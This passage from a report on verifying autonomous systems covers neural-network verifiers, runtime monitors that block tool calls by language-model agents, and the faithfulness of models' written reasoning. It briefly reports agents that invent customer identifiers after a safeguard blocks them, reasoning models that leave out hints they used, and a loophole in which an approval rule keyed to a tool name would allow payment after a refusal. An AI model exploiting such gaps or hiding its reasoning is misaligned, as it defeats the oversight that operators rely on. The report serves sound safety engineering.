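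Verifiable autonomy's direct contribution is a monitor that checks the assumptions of an earlier proof. An early version in the Liverpool group's cruise-control study warned when a driver accelerated unsafely. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues turned this into a general method in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (2021).

The developer lists the assumptions in a simple language with three kinds of statement. These specify which beliefs go together (for example, that the driver accelerates only when it is safe), the order in which beliefs can appear, and the effect an action always has. Software translates the list into an environment model, which the model checker AJPF uses for the proof. It also generates a run-time monitor from the same list, so the proof and the monitor always rely on the same assumptions.

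Ferrando and colleagues tested this on a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity, which patrolled four waypoints while moving its camera mast and its arm. AJPF ran out of memory when given no assumptions. With nine assumptions, including that a command to open the mast leads the rover to believe the mast is open, AJPF proved a property of the patrol in 51 seconds after exploring 10,438 states. The researchers then made the mast fail to open in the simulation, and the monitor reported the violation. The monitor took an average of 0.68 milliseconds to process each event and used almost no extra memory.

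The monitor reported the failure only when the rover issued its next command, to turn its wheels. The assumption required a message that the mast had opened but set no deadline for it, so the missing message alone was not a violation. A rover that waited for that message before doing anything else could have waited forever without triggering an alarm.

A monitor can also expose a bad assumption. In a new version of the cruise-control study, Ferrando and colleagues assumed that the car reaches the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated. Together with the assumption about safe acceleration, this reduced the model from 7,378 states to 2,947. But the cruise-control agent's own plans also accelerate the car toward the limit, so the proof left out an ordinary journey in which the driver never touches the pedal. The monitor would report a violation the first time such a journey occurred.

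Such a monitor checks only some of the assumptions that a proof needs in order to hold in the real world. It can detect an action that doesn't have its expected effect, or a combination of beliefs that the model left out. But it reads the agent's beliefs, so it can't detect an obstacle that the sensors miss.

Developers must also decide what happens after an alarm. During testing, they can correct the assumption and run the proof again. In service, Ferrando and colleagues suggest handing over to a person or a fail-safe system, which should not depend on the assumption that just failed. Suppose a car's backup is already braking for an obstacle 50 m away when the monitor detects that the brakes deliver only 4 m/s². If the car needs 60 m to stop at that rate, the alarm comes too late. A monitor that measured braking at every ordinary stop could raise the distance at which the backup starts braking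 to 60 m beforehand.

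## Proving properties of a neural network itself

A shield lets engineers use a neural network without knowing what it will do. Other researchers verify the network itself by reasoning about its arithmetic.

The problem always has the same form. Someone chooses a set of inputs and a condition on the output, and the claim is that the condition holds for every input in the set:

for every x in X, the output f(x) satisfies the condition

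Here f is the function the network computes. A verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output breaks the condition. If none exists, the claim is proved. AJPF could try every combination of an agent's percepts because each was either present or absent. A network's inputs are usually treated as continuous, so even one input between 0 and 1 can take infinitely many values.

### A network small enough to check by hand

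Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes a positive number on unchanged and outputs zero for a negative one. This network has one input, two ReLUs and one output:

```
h1 = ReLU(2x - 1)
h2 = ReLU(0.5 - x)
y  = h1 + h2
```

The property to prove is that y is at most 1.2 whenever x is between 0 and 1.

The method that takes the least computation is to pass the whole range of x through the network. As x goes from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 goes from −1 to 1, so h1 is between 0 and 1. Over the same range, 0.5 − x goes from 0.5 to −0.5, so h2 is between 0 and 0.5. The upper limits add up to 1.5, which is above 1.2, so these interval bounds don't prove the property. They don't disprove it either, because they are calculated separately even though h1 and h2 depend on the same x. The sum could reach 1.5 only if both were at their maximum at once, but h1 reaches its maximum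 at x = 1 and h2 at x = 0.

Splitting the range at x = 0.5 solves the problem.

| Range of x | h1 | h2 | Upper limit on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |

y stays below 1.2 in both halves, so two short calculations have proved the property for all of the infinitely many values of x in the range. If the property had been that y is at most 0.9, the check on the right half would have failed, and trying x = 1 would have produced a counterexample, since y is then exactly 1.

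This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound, splits any region where the bound is too loose, and repeats until it has an answer or runs out of time. The split at 0.5 works well because both ReLUs change state there. On either side, each ReLU stays active (passing its input on) or inactive (outputting zero), so the network's output is a straight line.

Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe a method called CROWN that keeps each bound as a formula in the original input. If a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output is never above the straight line joining the two ends:

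ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) ÷ (u − l)

For the small network, this gives h1 ≤ x and h2 ≤ 0.5 − 0.5x. Adding them gives y ≤ 0.5 + 0.5x, which is at most 1. CROWN therefore proves the property in one pass, because the two x terms partly cancel before it takes the maximum. Larger networks usually need splitting as well. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of its lines to tighten the bounds, then splits on the states of individual ReLUs and processes thousands of the resulting pieces at once on a graphics processor.

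The third main approach is constraint solving. It treats the network as a list of equations, adds the condition that y is greater than 1.2, and looks for a solution. Once the solver fixes the state of every ReLU, the equations are linear and a standard algorithm called simplex can solve them. Two ReLUs give four cases, and n ReLUs can give 2ⁿ. A network of 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

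In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case. Their program delays splitting the problem into cases. It represents each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, whose values can temporarily violate the ReLU function during the search. It repairs these violations one by one, and splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

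### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid other traffic. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and certified aircraft computers have limited memory. Engineers had replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs were the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs were scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the lowest score determined the advice.

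Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a bad response between the tested points. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these six.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
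| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | |
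| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

Reluplex ran 171 checks across all ten properties. It proved the property in 130, found counterexamples in 36 and timed out on 5. The 166 that finished took about ten days of computing.

The 35 violations of the second property arose because the networks were biased toward repeating their previous advice. The researchers later judged this bias acceptable, so the property was at fault. The last violation was a real error: the network disagreed with the table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the engineers planned to retrain the network. The study is therefore better evidence that proofs about networks are possible than that they find errors missed in testing, which the checks on the satellite agent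 did find.

Correct advice also does not guarantee that two aircraft will miss each other. Checking whether following the networks' advice would prevent collisions requires a model of how the aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues left that check for later.

### What verifiers can do in 2026

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools at an annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Every tool runs on hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, including those Reluplex had failed to solve, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

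The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN won, solving 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 92%, and the third-placed tool solved 79%. Thirteen tools were ranked. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when only seven tools were ranked.

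The overall share hides large differences between groups of problems.

| Problems | Parameters in each network | Number | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 80 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 62% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 80% |
| Image classifiers, 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
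| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

The table shows that the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network, VGGNet16, was easier than the transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller, though some of its problems let only a single pixel vary. The transformers belong to the same family of designs as language models, and their attention mechanism multiplies quantities together, which straight lines approximate badly. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer problems, had also filtered out the easy ones. On the traffic-sign problems, the tools found only counterexamples and proved no properties.

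Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then makes more mistakes. One set of networks in the contest was trained this way. One of them classified 84% of test images correctly, and proofs covered 66% of the images when each pixel could change by up to 2 brightness steps out of 255. Another network of the same design classified 57% correctly, and proofs covered 35% when the limit was 8 steps.

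### When verifiers disagree

The verifiers are programs too, and some of their answers were wrong. The organizers penalized one answer from α,β-CROWN, 58 from nnenum, 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 from Agate, whose developer blamed a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Vibecheck and the third-placed PyRAT had no penalties.

The organizers can easily test a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but a reported proof is much harder to test because the correct answer is usually unknown. The proof stands unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. Problems with easily found counterexamples had been removed from this set, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. For that reason, and because ACT had ten answers penalized on two other sets, its perfect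 score needs confirmation. In the long term, the organizers want to make tools produce proofs that a separate program can check.

Some disagreements between verifiers arise because many of them reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. The VNN-COMP organizers told participants in 2025 that some inputs broke a property on one machine but not on another. In 2026 they fixed the software that judged counterexamples. If an output was within 0.0001 of breaking the property, they accepted the counterexample but did not use it to overrule another tool's proof.

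*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing techniques for verifying neural networks cannot certify that the software is free of faults, because they do not examine the code that performs the calculation. The paper provides test problems written in plain C, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. The Liverpool group's guarantee was stronger on this point because AJPF ran the agent's own program.

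### No formula for a pedestrian

Like model checking, neural network verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a stated region, and when the property fails, it gives engineers an input that reproduces the failure. Finding properties worth proving has been harder.

Properties of ACAS Xu were unusually easy to specify because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. An engineer can write "the intruder is near and approaching from the left" as limits on five numbers. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call such properties domain-specific. A camera image is also a list of numbers, but nobody can write "contains a pedestrian" as limits on the brightness of pixels. If someone could, there would be little need to train a network to recognize pedestrians. The Liverpool group never had to write such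 a formula because its agents received beliefs such as `human` from other components.

Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take an image with a known label and check that the network gives the same label to every image that differs from it by at most a small amount ε in each pixel:

if every pixel of x′ is within ε of x, then label(x′) = label(x)

This property is useful because changes too small for people to see can make accurate networks misclassify images. But it covers only images very close to ones that somebody has already labeled. For the transformers in the contest, ε was 1 brightness level out of 255. When a pedestrian takes one step to the side, many pixels change by far more than that, and the proof no longer applies. Another set of problems allowed for camera movement, but one of its limits was a hundredth of a millimeter.

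Ideally, a specification would cover all the inputs the network will receive in use and no others. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition, so researchers approximate it with small regions around the training examples. The proofs don't cover inputs that fall between those regions, which are likely to include images of unfamiliar pedestrians.

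One way around this is to put a generator network in front of the network being verified. In a set of contest problems, the generator draws a road scene from five numbers, including the distance to the car ahead, and the other network estimates that distance from the picture. The verifier checks the two as a single network, so the property can require the estimate to be close to the true distance. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. The input numbers now have a meaning, but the proof covers only scenes that the generator can draw. Someone still has to show that real roads look like those scenes, the same difficulty critics raised about learned world models.

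Text presents a similar problem. The contest's *safeNLP* set includes small classifiers intended for chatbots, one of which detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The researchers generated paraphrases of a sentence, drew the smallest box containing the resulting points, and asked whether the classifier gave the right answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases and found counterexamples in 662. However, a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside it. The proofs also cover only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, not the much larger language model that produces its input.

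### The distance to frontier models

VGGNet16, with 138 million parameters, was the largest network in the 2026 contest. For transformers, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports tests on models of 1,200 to 265,000 parameters, the largest of which took about 54 seconds per example. It also extends its experiments to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The companies behind the leading models do not publish parameter counts, but Kimi K2, an openly available Chinese model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16.

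Bigger computers would close only part of this gap. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the verification of a wide network between two graphics processors, which halved the memory each one needed. But one version of their method had to fall back on interval bounds in places, and the error grew quickly with depth. Its lower bound was looser than that of CROWN alone by about 6 in a four-layer network and by almost 800 in a six-layer one. The bounds were still valid, but bounds that loose are rarely enough to prove a property.

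Language models also accept far more varied inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens. In the worst case, a verifier that can only query the model would have to try them all. One that reads the parameters can cover many inputs at once, as the interval method did for the small network, but the set of texts must have a compact description. The paper recommends restricting proofs to structured sets of this kind.

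For now, the method suits small networks whose inputs are physical measurements, though these can still be useful. Collins Aerospace, which took the altitude network to the FAA, contributed three networks that predict how much longer an aircraft part will last, each with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters. Some of the properties require the prediction to fall within an expected range when the sensor readings are within theirs. Seven tools solved all 62 problems, proving 45 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 17.

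## Rules and proofs for language-model agents

Verifiers can't yet handle a network the size of a leading language model. But an agent built on such a model also contains ordinary software, and engineers can attach rules and proofs to that.

A language-model agent runs in a loop. A program called a harness sends the model a text containing the user's request, a description of the available tools and a record of everything so far. The model generates more text, which may include reasoning and a tool call, such as `pay(invoice 17, $4000)`. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends the updated text to the model. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as finished. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, point out that the model's reasoning affects the outside world only through tool calls, which makes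 the call a natural place for a check.

Developers can check four things:

- the plan, if there is one before the agent starts
- each proposed call, before the harness runs it
- the sequence of calls so far
- any code the agent writes, before anyone uses it

Checking the plan comes closest to the older method, because it happens before the agent acts. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes AgentProof, a tool that turns an agent's workflow into a graph of steps and checks it against rules. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule requiring a human checkpoint. The check takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes, but a developer must define the steps in advance, and most agents choose their steps as they run.

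Researchers can also prove properties of the harness itself. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a harness written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proves limits on how information can flow through any agent that runs on it.

### A payment rule, step by step

Suppose that a company's agent pays suppliers, and must not pay before a manager approves. In temporal logic, the rule is:

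¬pay W approved

W means "weak until", so the rule forbids payment until an approval arrives, and forbids it forever if none does. The ordinary "until" in the air-taxi study would also require the approval to arrive eventually, which a monitor can't ensure. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) states a similar rule in terms of the past, with an alarm that goes off if there is a payment and there has been no approval so far.

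Xiao and colleagues use a version of temporal logic for runs that end, and their software compiles each rule into an automaton. For the payment rule, two states are enough:

| State | An approval arrives | The agent proposes a payment | The agent proposes anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (start) | Move to Approved | Block, stay in Waiting | Allow, stay in Waiting |
| Approved | Stay in Approved | Allow | Allow |

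A session might go like this:

1. The agent reads invoice 17. The automaton allows the call and stays in Waiting.
2. The agent proposes to pay $4,000. The automaton blocks the call, and the harness tells the model that it needs approval first.
3. The agent asks the manager, who approves. The automaton moves to Approved.
4. The agent proposes the payment again, and the harness carries it out.

The guarantee holds whatever text the model produces, as long as every payment has to go through the harness. AJPF needed the agent's program to explore every possible run. Like a shield, this automaton follows only the run in progress and requires no information about the model.

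Two states are too few for real use because one approval would allow any number of payments, so the monitor has to track each invoice separately. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) does this for business travel, where a company's manual requires the agent to check the distance before booking. A check for Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. Approvals can also expire. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes a monitor for computer repairs that blocks a destructive step if the approval is missing or out of date.

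Someone also has to decide what counts as an approval. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* identifies approvals by tool name, and its list of approval words includes "request_approval". Taken literally, this would let the agent pay after asking the manager, even if the manager refused. A safer rule would check the result of the request.

A monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which state that something never happens. *VIGIL* (2026) credits this result to earlier work by Schneider. If the rule is that the agent must eventually pay every approved invoice, no single call breaks it, so the monitor has nothing to block. Anand and colleagues address this by blocking the call that ends the session until every duty is met, but the agent could still use up its allotted calls without paying.

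### After the block

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* collects results for several systems that enforce rules as the agent runs. AgentSpec lets developers write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. It prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs by code-writing agents and took milliseconds per rule. Agent-C applies rules about sequences of tool calls while the model is still writing a call, and steers the model toward a call that complies. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

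Another study in the survey had much worse results. Its safeguards blocked up to 94% of rule-breaking actions by two open models handling simulated customer transactions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, they kept inventing customer identifiers instead of finding a permitted way to proceed. The survey rates the evidence for all these results at its lowest grade of certainty, since each rests on one or two studies in narrow fields.

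The contrast suggests that the help an agent gets after a block matters as much as the block. Agent-C supplies a compliant call. Anand and colleagues compute one from a game between the agent and its environment, like the game between valve and water that produced the water tank's shield. Their software marks a call as unsafe if the agent could no longer finish compliantly after it, and as progressing if it helps fulfill an open duty. An agent that tries to book too early learns that it should check the distance first. Small open models with this guidance followed the manuals better than proprietary models without it.

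### Proving that a workflow fits together

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, use Lean to check a workflow whose steps are instructions to a language model. Their library has three layers:

1. The first checks the structure, for example that no step reads a variable before an earlier step has written it.
2. The second gives each step preconditions and postconditions, and Lean checks that earlier steps establish whatever a later step needs.
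3. The third examines an actual run to find the step that failed. It uses Lean where possible, and otherwise other programs or a language model acting as judge.

Lean4Agent's second layer assumes that the model performs each step correctly and proves that the steps fit together. The Liverpool group instead proved that its agents chose correctly and assumed that their actions worked. Formally, Lean4Agent assumes only that when a step's preconditions hold, some possible output of the model meets the step's postconditions, so the proof shows that the workflow can succeed but doesn't guarantee that it will. Language models also write these conditions from the plain-language instructions.

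The researchers tested five models on 50 hard software problems and 100 questions about AI papers. Workflows that passed the check outperformed those that failed by 14.80% on the software problems and 9.07% on the questions. This is decent evidence that the check detects badly specified workflows, although those that pass may also be better written in other ways. Using the third layer's findings to revise workflows added another 7.47% on the software problems, though some of that gain may come from having another attempt at the same problem.

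### Rules and a model-based checker in radiology

Fixed rules are predictable but can't interpret a document. A language model can, but its verdicts are less reliable. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) measured what each contributes.

Six agents (Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1-Sol and four open models) did paperwork for a simulated German radiology department. They recorded whether anyone had told the referring doctor about a finding, drafted notes for tumor boards and updated follow-up recommendations. Of the 48 invented scenarios, 43 had a second version in which an outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement. Each agent worked through all 91 versions under three sets of safeguards, for a total of 1,638 runs.

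The first set was basic permissions. The second added 11 rules, including requirements that a cited document exist, be current and belong to the same patient and examination. The third added an open model, Gemma-4-31B, which checked whether the sources supported the agent's statement. When an action was blocked, the agent received the reason and could revise the action twice.

| Safeguards | Runs with a serious error | Tasks completed correctly | Blocks that were justified |
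|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | 60.1% | |
| Permissions and rules | 16.7% | 63.4% | 71 of 196 |
| Permissions, rules and checker | 13.2% | 64.9% | 191 of 595 |

The rules' effect was small and may have been zero, since the 95% interval runs from 6.1 percentage points fewer errors to 0.5 more. Adding the checker reduced errors by a further 3.5 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 6.3.

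In one run, an agent was reporting on a scan that showed an unexpected pulmonary embolism, which nobody had yet communicated. The agent added a finding from the previous day's X-ray, marked as already communicated. A rule blocked the entry because the X-ray belonged to another examination. The agent removed the entry and asked for someone to tell the referring doctor about the embolism.

The rules worked there because the mistake was in the paperwork. In another scenario, an outside letter located a collapsed lung on the left and the department's report located it on the right. A rule can confirm that the letter exists and belongs to the patient, but not which side is correct. Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of runs, equally often whether or not they went on to make a serious error, so those that made one had usually read the false statement and believed it.

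A scripted version of the correct workflow passed the rules in every scenario, because the researchers required this before the study began. The checker was stricter, and in development tests it allowed 16 or 17 of 20 correct workflows and stopped 24 of 25 scripted attacks. In the main study, about two-thirds of all blocks were unnecessary. These unnecessary blocks did not measurably reduce the number of tasks completed, probably because the agents learned why they were blocked and could try again, but in a hospital each would require a revision or take up a person's time.

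Two of the agents made no fewer errors with a stronger checker, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The choice of agent mattered more than the safeguards. With permissions alone, serious errors ranged from 7.3% of runs for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3.

### What replaces the belief operator

AJPF's property language had five operators. Two of them, A for actions and P for percepts, carry over to tool calls because the harness records every call and every result. It has no such record of beliefs, goals or intentions, which the other three operators describe.

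If a programmer deletes a BDI agent's belief `obstacle`, the plan for stopping no longer applies. So when a recorded belief satisfied a plan's guard, that belief was, by construction, a cause of the agent's choice. A language model has no such store of beliefs. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) observe in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that older knowledge-based systems had a "tell" operation, which added a fact permanently. Telling a language model that Google has a new chief executive changes its answers only in that conversation.

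The obvious substitute is the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines this reasoning as faithful if the prompt influences the answer through it. If the prompt's influence bypasses the reasoning, the reasoning may look plausible without describing what produced the answer.

One test of faithfulness is to add a hint to a question and see whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models, which are trained to write out their thinking, disclosed the hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. The same paper cites Young's 2026 tests of 12 open models, in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on how a model was trained than on its size. In other experiments, described in *Lie to Me* (2026), researchers cut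 the reasoning short, insert mistakes or paraphrase it to see whether the answer changes.

A correct answer does not show that the reasoning given for it is faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers across the models and tasks it tested.

Written reasoning tends to be more faithful on hard problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also connects the causal role of reasoning to difficulty. A model that has to work out a long plan in writing may be unable to hide it. Monitoring that text is worthwhile, but a proof requires more than a tendency to be faithful. A formula such as □(B obstacle → ◇A stop) would have no fixed meaning if B referred to whatever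 the model had written.

Developers can still write rules about recorded facts. For example, whether the approval tool returned "yes" for invoice 17 doesn't depend on what the model believes. Such rules cover what the agent did and what it could have known. They can't establish that it never knowingly chose harm, which was the kind of claim the Liverpool group wanted to make.

### Learned components inside BDI agents

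Another option is to keep the BDI agent and give particular jobs to learned components. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) reviews 98 papers on agents that combine the two, including some that fit the BDI pattern without using the name. Half used language models. Eighty-one dealt with representing beliefs or with planning, and only seven with revising beliefs when new information conflicts with old. Agiollo and Omicini think researchers avoid steps like belief revision because they require formal checking, which black-box models make difficult.

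Whether a proof about the agent's choices survives depends on the job that the learned component does.

| Job of the learned component | Effect on the proof |
|---|---|
| Turning sensor data or requests into beliefs | Survives, if the checker tried every combination of beliefs |
| Suggesting an action, which the agent stores as a belief | Survives, if the checker tried every suggestion |
| Choosing among the plans that apply | Survives only if the property holds whichever plan the agent picks |
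| Writing new plans | Lapses until somebody checks each new plan |
| Storing beliefs as free text | No longer applies, because the guards have no fixed symbols to test |

The vehicle that followed a path into an obstacle illustrates the third row. If its programmer had only swapped the two plans, a language model choosing between them could still pick the wrong one. Correcting the guard would prevent this by making the wrong plan unavailable.

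Researchers have built examples of the first two kinds. In a 2024 example, a neural network's output becomes a belief that determines which plans apply. In a 2021 example, a decision tree recommends an action, and the agent either follows the recommendation or relies on knowledge coded by experts. Luckcuck and colleagues make a similar division in their nuclear rover. These designs don't guarantee that the agent's beliefs are true. Agiollo and Omicini warn that neural networks can be unreliable or overconfident, so turning their output into a yes-or-no belief takes care.

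### Cheaper proofs

Modeling part of Remote Agent by hand took 12 person-weeks. AI now does much of the labor of writing proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) argues that this labor, more than any limit of the theory, has kept verified software out of everyday engineering.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Model Checking*, combine language models with a bounded model checker, which looks for violations within a fixed number of steps. Their principle is "agents propose, solvers verify". One of their examples is a function that reads four bytes from memory:

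1. A language model proposes a condition for using the function safely, that the address it receives is not empty.
2. The model checker finds a counterexample, an address with fewer than four readable bytes after it.
3. The system looks for code in the project that could pass such an address to the function, and finds none.
4. The language model tightens the condition to require four readable bytes, and the checker proves the function safe under it.

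The researchers ran the system on 600 functions of VibeOS, an operating system that its developer wrote with substantial help from AI. The model calls cost an estimated $90, or 15 cents per function. The system reported 43 possible bugs, and the researchers confirmed 21 by reading the code. They also submitted 42 corrections to Linux, and its maintainers had accepted 14 of them by late November.

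These results are narrower than a full proof because they hold only up to the chosen number of steps and under the conditions that the language model inferred. Step 4 could hide a real bug by ruling out the input that triggers it. The system therefore tests whether any known caller could supply such an input, but code outside the project might still supply one.

Full proofs have become cheaper too. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that AI agents wrote the proofs for xv6, a small teaching operating system, which was verified in 102 days. This cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus the cost of rented computers. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, working evenings and weekends, directed AI agents that produced a machine-checked proof of a theorem from 1990, and within weeks a related chip design was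 ready for manufacture.

A proof checker makes this speed usable because it tests every step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. But the same paper notes that AI has made candidate proofs easier to produce without, by itself, making them easier to trust. Someone still has to read the theorem and decide whether it is the right one. Some newer tools also give up part of the guarantee. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) offers developers push-button answers with a proof about a model of the program, but no assurance that the model matches the program.

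Reducing human labor would have helped the Liverpool group less than it helps people who verify operating systems, because AJPF already ran the agent's program without a hand-made model, and its main difficulty was the number of cases to check. An AI-written proof might avoid listing the cases, as the informal argument about the ethical layer's comparisons did, but these studies did not try that on BDI agents.

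Choosing the property to prove remains the harder part to delegate. For xv6, people typed 6,058 prompts. Most were short requests, such as to finish a particular proof. In the long ones, people told the agents which abstraction to use or rejected one the agents had proposed. People also can't leave the translation from plain language to a model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a test in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, put planning problems into a formal language correctly only 24.8% of the time. Newer models may do better. Anand and colleagues have one language model translate the manual and another write test cases, then revise until the two agree, but they acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove the translation right.

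Sometimes a rule has no right translation. Suppose the manager approves invoice 17 for $4,000 and the supplier then adds $200 for shipping. The rule "no payment before approval" does not settle whether the agent may pay $4,200. Once someone at the company decides, a developer can add the condition to the automaton in a minute.
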